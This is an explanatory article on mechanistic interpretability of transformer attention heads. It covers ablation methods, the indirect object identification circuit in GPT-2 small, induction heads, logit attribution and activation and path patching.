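# Attention heads that preserve task context under ablation in transformer circuits

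## Attention heads, circuits and what ablation measures

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token position to another. Much of this research still uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

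Some attention heads carry the task context, the information in a prompt that determines the right answer, such as which of two names to repeat or which relation a few worked examples have in common. Researchers look for these heads partly by ablation. They replace a head's output with something uninformative, run the model again and see how the prediction changes. Removing a head that clearly supplies the answer sometimes leaves the answer almost intact. To interpret such a result, we need to know what the head adds to the model's computation and what the ablation removed.

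### What a head reads and writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of a transformer on which the later studies build. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position. In every layer the attention heads take the residual stream as input and add their outputs to it, and then an MLP layer (a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time) does the same. So the final vector $r$ at a position is a plain sum of the embedding $e$, the head outputs $a_h$ and the MLP outputs $m_l$:

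$$r = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$$

The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the normalisation, the step from vector to logits is linear, so each token's logit is also a sum with one term per component. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the score for "Mary" came from one head.

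Components can only add to the residual stream, so a head's output stays there for all later layers unless a later component adds its negative.

Inside a head, two things happen that are separate in the mathematics. For position $i$ the head computes

$$a_h(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and the $W$ matrices are learned weights (a constant scaling factor inside the softmax is left out). The query-key part, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, compares the current position with each position up to and including it and produces the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one. It settles where the head reads. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, settles what the head writes once it has read there. Two heads can attend to the same name and do opposite things with it, one raising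 the name's logit and the other lowering it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if one freezes the attention weights, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can affect the answer just by changing where a later head attends, even if it writes no information about the answer.

### The indirect object task

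The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small continues the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, while John is its subject. A simple rule that solves the task is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The task context is the name Mary and the fact that John has been mentioned before.

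The usual score is the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at 3.56 "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averages only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

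Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the effect of any component that merely signals "a name comes next", since such a component raises both logits equally. This leaves the part of the computation that distinguishes the names. The score is also continuous, so it can reflect a large drop in the model's confidence even when accuracy stays near its maximum. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about this weakness of accuracy scores.

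Absolute values do not transfer well between papers, though. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a logit difference of 2.57 on the same model and task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its prompts. Differences in prompts and scoring can produce gaps of that size, so it is safer to compare conditions within one study.

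Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads in seven roles. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and "S" stands for the subject, John.

| Role | Where it acts | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "went", right after the first "John" | Attends one position back and records there that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token head | the second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes the position of the repeated name |
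| Induction head | the second "John" | Attends to "went", thanks to the previous-token head's record, and signals the same repetition |
| S-inhibition head (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | the final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | the final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | the final "to" | Attends to names in the same way and lowers their logits |
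| Backup name mover (eight heads) | the final "to" | Does little of this work normally, and copies the name once the name movers are gone |

Only heads in the last three roles write names to the output. Heads in the other four identify the repeated name and pass that information on, much of it as a location. Wang and colleagues separated the position and identity signals in the S-inhibition heads' output and found that the position of the first "John" influenced the name movers more than the identity of the name did. So task context need not resemble the answer, and in some heads it is closer to a pointer to a position in the text.

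In this literature, a circuit is a set of model components and connections that someone claims produces a particular behaviour. Ablation is part of what the claim means, since Wang and colleagues run a circuit on its own by ablating every head outside it and examining the resulting logits. Their circuit includes only attention heads, and they left the MLP layers running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model failed at the task when they knocked out all of those layers together. The 26 heads in the circuit are an account of how information moves between positions, and they rely on MLP computation that the study did not explain.

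### Three ways to remove a head

Nobody can take a head out of a trained model and leave a neutral gap. Something has to stand where its output stood, and the choice decides what the experiment removes. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a prompt $x$ as an average plus a deviation specific to that prompt:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

For a name mover, $\mu_h$ contains what the head writes on every prompt of this type, including the information that a name comes next. $\delta_h(x)$ contains the information that, for this prompt, the name is Mary. The three common ablations treat the two terms differently.

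- Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, so $\mu_h$ and $\delta_h(x)$ both go.
- Mean ablation replaces it with $\mu_h$, the head's average over some reference set of prompts. Only the variation goes.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt $x'$, which is $\mu_h + \delta_h(x')$. The average stays, and another prompt's variation takes the place of the original one.

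Zero ablation replaces a head's output with an arbitrary value, but later layers may have come to rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. The head conveys nothing about the prompt, but zeroing it could badly damage the model. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more components in the reduced model to maintain its performance when they used zero ablation, as one would expect if some of those components mattered only for the constant part of their output.

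Mean ablation has a different problem. The average is taken over a set of reference prompts, and any information that is constant across them survives the ablation. Every prompt in the indirect object task contains a repeated name, so averaging a duplicate-token head's output over those prompts leaves the signal "some name occurs twice" in $\mu_h$. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names and no repeats. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Prompt length can cause trouble too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that at the last position of the longest prompt in a dataset, the average comes from that prompt alone and still identifies it.

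Open-ended tasks may have no matched reference set. Park and colleagues studied heads in models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from a comparison group. The researchers switched to zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, and they took a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

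Resample ablation keeps each replacement realistic, because the head does produce such outputs. But a single replacement also adds its own content. If $x'$ is a prompt about Anna, the name mover now promotes "Anna". Results vary considerably between draws, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) used 15 alternative prompts.

The choice of ablation method matters more in some cases than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, but the standard deviations were about six on each, so the two results are hard to distinguish. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that step from an item such as "Monday" to the next in the series, reports that switching from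 mean to resample ablation changed little. Both comparisons concern heads with strong, input-dependent effects, so their results may not apply to a head whose output is mostly constant.

Ablation can also go wrong through a simple coding error. Standard code concatenates the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one output matrix, which is mathematically the same as giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the results. To ablate one head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the multiplication. Afterwards every channel holds a mixture of all the heads, so zeroing "the head's channels" removes a bit of each. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared zeroing before and after the multiplication on a controlled copying task. The effects the two methods assigned to individual heads were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$),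 and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing before the multiplication gave a stable ranking of all 144 heads across separate halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the problem was the code and not single-head ablation itself.

### Direct and total effect

After ablating a head, we can ask how much the head itself was adding to the answer's logit and, separately, how much that logit changes when the rest of the model runs without the head.

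Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of the right answer on prompt $x$, and let $w$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises it, with the final normalisation held at its original scale. The direct effect of head $h$ is its own term in the sum:

$$DE_h = w \cdot a_h(x)$$

One ordinary run of the model is enough to compute it. The total effect needs an intervention. Replace the head's output with some $\tilde a_h$, recompute every later component, and take the change:

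$$TE_h = \ell\left(x \mid a_h \leftarrow \tilde a_h\right) - \ell(x)$$

McGrath and colleagues state both definitions in the language of causal inference. They obtain the direct effect by making the same replacement while holding every other component at its value on the original prompt. The logit then changes by $w \cdot (\tilde a_h - a_h)$, which is close to $-DE_h$ when the replacement itself contributes almost nothing to the answer's logit. Either definition applies to the logit difference if $w$ is replaced by the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John".

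If no later component depended on the head, the total effect would equal $-DE_h$. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example of a head that has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. With invented numbers for the rest of the model, the head might contribute 0.5, one later head 0.1 and everything else 3.0, for a logit of 3.6. Deleting the first head while holding the later one at its old output gives a logit of 3.1, a loss of 0.5. If the later head instead recomputes its output and contributes 0.4, the logit is 3.4 and the total effect is $-0.2$. The difference of 0.3 is self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the loss.

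McGrath and colleagues report that in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the direct effect of ablation was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. They also explain why one would expect the opposite. Ablating a useful head removes its own contribution and deprives every later component that used its output. Those components should work worse, if they change at all, so the total loss should be at least as large as the direct effect.

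The expectation is clearly right for some heads. A component can directly affect the next token only if it writes at the final position, because an attention head has to carry anything written elsewhere to that position. In the running example, the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", so their direct effect on "Mary" is zero and they can contribute to the answer only through other heads. The S-inhibition heads do write at the final "to", but their output matters because it influences the name movers' queries. Ranking heads by direct effect would miss most of this circuit.

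Normalisation complicates both measures. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale that depends on the whole vector, so removing a head slightly changes the scale and therefore every other component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda show that, as a result, even a head in the last layer, with nothing after it that could respond, can have a total effect that differs from its direct effect.

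### Two senses of preserving task context

"Heads that preserve task context" describes two kinds of head rather than an established class. Some heads carry the task information in the intact model, as the three name movers do when they copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, while others carry it only when other parts fail, as the backup name movers do. Gong and colleagues call the first kind primary and the second backup, and describe backup heads as dormant while the primary heads are working.

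Primary and backup heads call for different evidence. For a primary head, one can leave the rest of the model intact and either measure the head's direct effect or use activation patching, which copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For a backup head, one must remove the primary heads before measuring. Ablating heads one at a time in an otherwise intact model does not distinguish the cases, because a small total effect is consistent with three kinds of head: one unrelated to the task, a backup head that has not yet had to compensate, and a primary head whose loss the backups have compensated for.

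## What attention patterns and weights show about copying heads

Researchers can study an attention head without changing the model. They can record where the head attends, multiply out its weight matrices to see what it would output for any token it attends to, and project its actual output onto the logits. These methods need at most one ordinary run of the model, so a search for copying heads often starts with them. Researchers can then ablate the heads they find to measure how much the model depends on them.

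### How an induction head copies

Induction heads have the clearest known mechanism of any copying heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe them as heads that continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after A B ... A. If a text mentions "Professor Okafor" and reaches "Professor" again some lines later, two heads in different layers work together to predict "Okafor".

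1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a record into the residual stream there: "preceded by Professor".
2. At the second "Professor", the induction head's query matches positions that carry this record. "Okafor" has it, so the head attends to "Okafor".
3. The induction head's output-value weights copy the token it reads, which raises the logit of "Okafor" as the next token.

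The matching in the second step is visible in the weights. If the previous-token head $p$ attends fully to the first A, it adds $W_O^p W_V^p\, x_A$ to the residual stream at B. Write $x_{A'}$ for the residual stream at the second A. The induction head's attention score for B then contains the term

$$x_{A'}^\top \left( W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^p W_V^p \right) x_A$$

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. In an induction head, the result is large when the two are the same. B's identity hardly affects where the head attends, but B is the token the head then copies. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head has to read what an earlier head wrote, and earlier work by Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

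Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern, so one can't tell from the pattern which earlier heads an induction head relies on.

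### Scoring attention and copying

Olsson and colleagues found the weights of large models too hard to analyse, and defined induction heads by their behaviour, as heads that pass two tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot just be completing a familiar phrase.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention from each token to the tokens that had followed it in earlier repeats. (Their recipe literally describes the token before the earlier occurrence, but their definition makes clear that they mean the one induction would predict next.) *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1000$ common tokens and repeats it once:

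$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Position $N+k$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $k$ in the first, so $A_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on that following token.

The copying score measures how strongly the head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues passed the head's output directly through the unembedding matrix, subtracted the mean logit and kept only the logits the head raised. They then calculated the share of that increase that went to the attended token and rescaled it to run from $-1$ to $1$.

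The two scores can come apart. These are three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues examined:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the word in the other language that corresponds to the next word of the translation, but it often fails to raise the correct word's logit directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. If so, a head with a low copying score may still carry the information, because the score only measures the head's direct effect on the logits.

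An attention score alone is less informative than a measure of the whole head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces heads to the training examples that shaped them. When the researchers replaced a probe of the whole induction head with one that measured only prefix matching, the method got worse at finding examples that promote induction. They take this as a sign that the value and output weights also matter for induction.

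The test text also affects the scores. Olsson and colleagues report that without a start-of-sequence token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got anomalously low scores on the random sequences.

### What the weights can show

A copying score can also be computed directly from the weights. Multiplying the token embeddings, the head's $W_O W_V$ and the unembedding matrix gives a matrix of how much attending to each token changes the logit of every token. If this matrix has a positive eigenvalue, some mixture of tokens raises its own logits when the head attends to it, as expected from copying. With eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, the ratio $\sum_k \lambda_k / \sum_k |\lambda_k|$ summarises how far the positive ones dominate. In small attention-only models, this ratio agreed well with Olsson and colleagues' behavioural score.

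Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to the name movers of GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt in the indirect object task. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name then appears among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative name movers, which suppress names, they reversed the sign of the matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

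The calculation assumes perfect attention, so it shows what a head could copy, but whether the head does so on a real prompt depends on where it attends. Wang and colleagues measured this and found that the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more these heads attended to a name, the further their output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 prompts. Together, the weights and activations are good evidence that these heads copy names during the task.

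Weights can even suggest which heads work together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of components by how well the directions one writes to line up with the directions the other reads from:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the reader's input matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average $1/d$ for a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, so the chance level of $C$ in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. The strongest links between heads recovered the known induction circuits without any prompts. One cluster of linked heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. However, the paper notes that the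 map shows the channels the weights permit, whether or not a given text uses them. The evidence that copying depends on this cluster comes from the ablation.

### Ranking heads by what they write towards the answer

Direct logit attribution ranks heads by their direct effect, $w \cdot a_h$. For the logit difference, this value is positive for heads that favour Mary and negative for heads that favour John. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects by patching activations rather than by this projection, and found that the three name movers contributed most to the right answer and the two negative name movers worked most strongly against it.

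Positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so it is hard to say what share of an answer one component supplies. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, examined contributions to the predicted token in 18 models, treating each MLP unit and each single channel of an attention head as a component. In the median model, the contributions against the token added up to seven times the net. If the net is 1, there are 8 units in favour and 7 against, so a component that contributes 0.5 supplies half of the net but only about 3% of the 15 units of total activity. Oskin needed between 3,000 and 200,000 components to account for a prediction when counting shares of the total, but only a few dozen when counting shares of the net.

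Oskin also checked the attribution counts by removing components. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components carried 90% of the net attribution for a prediction, but removing 13 was enough to change the answer, while removing 13 random ones was not. A high attribution rank is therefore a useful clue to which components matter, but even by the more favourable count, most of the ranked components could be removed without changing the answer.

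A more awkward problem is that later components can remove what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some heads do this to free up space in the residual stream. They had seen heads that mostly attend to the current token and have output-value matrices with large negative eigenvalues. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a four-layer model. They used the ratio $r \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$ to measure how much of a head's output $b$ remains in a later residual stream $r$. The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing is left in that direction.

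For head 2 of layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 had run, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output. To check that they were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the values these heads read and changed nothing else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading the early head's output.

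This erasure distorts the ranking. Direct logit attribution counts the early head's whole output as if it all reached the end of the model, and assigns the matching negative amounts to the erasing heads. Across the model's top two predictions on ordinary text, the contributions of the early head and the erasing heads were correlated at $-0.70$, and the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. The sum over all heads is still correct, but the early head's term does not measure its share of the answer.

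Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to show how misleading this can be. After one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Attribution credits the early head with supporting "bottom", but that support barely changed when they fed the head unrelated text instead, in 300 variants. The head's output points towards "bottom" regardless of the input, so the attribution doesn't show that the head responds to the contrast with "top". The same swap strongly affected four other heads with high attributions on these prompts, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

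This evidence comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the prompts to expose the problem. They recommend adding activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would cancel a constant push towards "bottom". Erasure also affects ablation, because removing the early head leaves the later heads with less to erase.

### Testing attention patterns against ablation

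Heads selected for a task-specific attention pattern can be unnecessary for the task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models from different training pipelines. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, of which it uses about one billion for each token. The four tasks were indirect object identification, completing a year range with a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

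Xu first screened the heads by their attention. A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention to the positions that matter for that pattern, divided by a baseline for the other positions. Xu labeled each head by its strongest pattern if its selectivity was high enough, at least 100 for a previous-token head and at least 50 for an induction head. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the companion paper that sets out the method, gives a formula in which the baseline is uniform attention. That formula cannot produce the ratios in the millions that the paper reports for some heads, so Xu presumably calculated the baseline from the attention that the other positions actually received.

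For the individual tasks, Xu looked for heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the relevant earlier token and usually selected the top five. Xu then mean-ablated these heads together and measured how much the model's performance dropped. As a control, Xu drew ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, excluding the selected heads. Without such a control, a researcher could keep trying attention patterns until an ablation happened to reduce performance.

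The year task shows that a head's attention pattern is weak evidence of what the head does. After a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. All three models did so on 99.6% of prompts. Xu chose the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the starting year ("32" in this example). The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after each ablation.

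| Model | Five heads attending to the starting year | Previous-token heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −68.6 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −4.6 | −6.0 | 0 |

In Pythia, the attention pattern identified heads that the model needs. In OLMo, removing the heads with the same pattern barely changed accuracy. In OLMoE, removing either the task-specific heads or the previous-token heads hurt performance somewhat, and Xu concludes that this model does most of the task with its previous-token heads. The evidence for that is thin. The 1.4-point accuracy gap between the two ablations amounts to seven of the 500 prompts, and the score margin between valid and invalid years fell slightly more without the task-specific heads (2.33) than without the previous-token heads (2.21), which weakly favors the opposite conclusion.

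Accuracy alone would also miss the contribution of the five heads in OLMo. Ablating them cut the margin by 1.98, from about 5.0, which left enough for the model to keep its top answer. Similarly, in OLMoE on the indirect object task, ablating the heads that attend to the subject's name (a screen for S-inhibition heads) left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. This reduced the odds in favour of the right name from about 52:1 to about 2.6:1.

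Of all the heads Xu screened as possible name movers, head 13.1 in Pythia had the strongest preference for the indirect object, attending to it about 20 times as much as to the subject. Yet ablating it along with the next four candidates raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. In OLMoE, ablating the top five name-mover candidates lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.5 points for random heads.

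Xu's explanation is that Pythia computes the answer in earlier layers, and that the late heads attend to the right name without contributing much. Another experiment by Xu makes that less certain. Pythia lost 33 points when Xu ablated only the subject-attending heads, and 53 points when Xu also ablated the name-mover candidates. After the second ablation, the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. Removing heads that contribute little should not increase the loss so much. The result fits better with two groups of heads that partly compensate for each other, in which case ablating either group alone underestimates its contribution.

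Some heads with the right pattern lowered accuracy. On the task of recalling who lives where, Pythia's top five candidates all attended slightly more to the right city than to the wrong one, yet ablating them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, as many heads in these models do. When Xu excluded such heads and took the next candidates, ablation lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, so the screen now seemed to be finding useful heads. In OLMo, the same correction made the screen less effective. Ablating the original candidates had lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, but ablating their replacements lowered it by only 0.8. Xu therefore recommends also ablating each candidate individually. Xu considers Pythia on this task the only clear case of a screen finding heads that interfere.

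The study covers 12 combinations of task and model, with one trained copy of each model. This is enough to show that an attention pattern found in one model may not play the same role in another. The specific heads may differ even between copies of one model. In Xu's companion paper, six small models trained from different random seeds all learned the same retrieval task, each with different heads.

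Attention patterns and weights can show that a head attends to a name and is able to copy it, and logit attribution can show that its output favours that name. Testing whether the model depends on the head requires intervening on that output and measuring what changes.

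## Finding heads that carry the task by activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the prompts differ only in which name is repeated, the patch changes only the information in the head's output that depends on that difference. It preserves any information common to both prompts, such as the sentence structure and the fact that a name comes next, whereas replacing the output with zeros would remove that too.

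### Copying one activation between two prompts

The basic procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, looks like this on the indirect object task:

1. Take a clean prompt, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and a corrupted prompt in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". The right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on one of the prompts and cache its activations, that is, store every head's output at every position.
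3. Run the model on the other prompt and overwrite one head's output at one position with the cached value. All later components recompute from there.
4. Measure the logit difference, then repeat with the next head.

The tokens in the two prompts have to line up by position, because the procedure copies an activation to the same numbered position in the other prompt. If one prompt had an extra token, the output for "gave" could be copied to the position of "a". Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

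To compare heads, one can express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", whichever prompt the model is given. A score of 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean one, and 0 means it behaves like the corrupted one.

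An experiment by Wang and colleagues supplies most of the numbers for an example. On clean prompts, the logit difference was 3.55. They then inserted the outputs that the four S-inhibition heads (the heads that turn the name movers away from John) had produced on the corrupted prompts, and it fell to −3.16. The corrupted prompts are the same sentences with the two roles exchanged, so their own logit difference should average about −3.55. That gives

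$$R = \frac{-3.16 - (-3.55)}{3.55 - (-3.55)} = \frac{0.39}{7.10} \approx 0.05$$

Changing four heads out of 144 moved the model about 95% of the way from one answer to the other.

The score can mislead when the corrupted run strongly prefers the wrong name. A patch that only damaged the model and left it with no preference would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.5 without restoring any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two names separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, and suggests patching unrelated activations as a control.

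The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment traces. Wang and colleagues used this to separate the identity and position signals in the S-inhibition heads' output. They replaced the heads' outputs in clean runs with outputs from several sets of altered prompts. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Repeated name in the source prompt | First mention in the original position | First mention in the other position |
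|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 (clean run) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The value of −0.99 comes from prompts that begin "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John". The right answer to those prompts is still "Mary", yet inserting the heads' outputs from them made the model rate "John" as more likely. The outputs contained a pointer to the first or second name, which picks out the wrong person in the clean prompt. Wang and colleagues approximated all six results by adding or subtracting 2.31 for the position and 0.99 for the name. The pointer seems to be relative, because taking the outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of John left the logit difference practically unchanged.

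### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Noising is the same operation as resample ablation.

Suppose heads A and B each copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, and the model answers correctly as long as at least one of them does. On the corrupted prompt, neither does. Restoring either head's clean output brings back the correct answer, so the sufficiency test finds both heads. Corrupting only one head in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still supplies the name, so the necessity test finds neither. If the model instead needs both heads, the results are reversed.

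| Replacement | Either head will do | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | Answer restored | No change |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | No change | Answer lost |

If heads only added fixed amounts to the logit difference, the direction of patching would not change the size of the effect. A head that contributes 1.5 would raise the logit difference by 1.5 in one experiment and lower it by 1.5 in the other. A difference between the two sizes therefore indicates that later components combine the heads' outputs or respond to changes in them. Backup heads create a partial version of the case where either head is enough, so corrupting a name mover tends to understate its contribution.

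Some prompt pairs can't be used to detect a disagreement between the two patching directions. With the role-swapped prompts in the calculation above, exchanging the names turns one experiment into the other, so the average results over many prompts must agree. The two directions can give different results when the corrupted prompt removes the task information instead of reversing it, for example by using three unrelated names.

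A high recovery score also doesn't mean that a head does the task alone. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the earlier layers' results from the clean prompt. Restoring the name movers' outputs could therefore bring back "Mary" even though the S-inhibition heads in that run were still responding to the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a set of activations that restores the answer to a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the information passes, although the components that produced it come earlier.

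### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

Ordinary patching lets a head's changed output reach every later component, so it can't show which connection matters. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name mover heads.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and cache both.
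2. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. The MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so Wang and colleagues' "direct effect" includes slightly more than a head's own term in the sum of logits. Their altered prompts contained three unrelated names, and they averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

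The search began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Its first step identified the name movers and the negative name movers.

Next, they asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The name movers' values appeared to just copy the name being read, and the keys at "Mary" come from early in the sentence, before John is repeated, which left the queries. Patching the connections into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

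The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so another head must have brought that position there. Wang and colleagues patched the connections into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with a clear effect: two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with the positions exchanged caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping the position produced less than 8% of that drop.

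The last step was to find what the induction heads rely on. Two mechanisms can produce their attention pattern, one through the keys and the other through the queries, so path patching can distinguish them. Patching into the keys at the word after the first "John" identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, while patching into the queries had no significant effect. GPT-2 small's induction heads therefore seem to use the key-based mechanism on this task.

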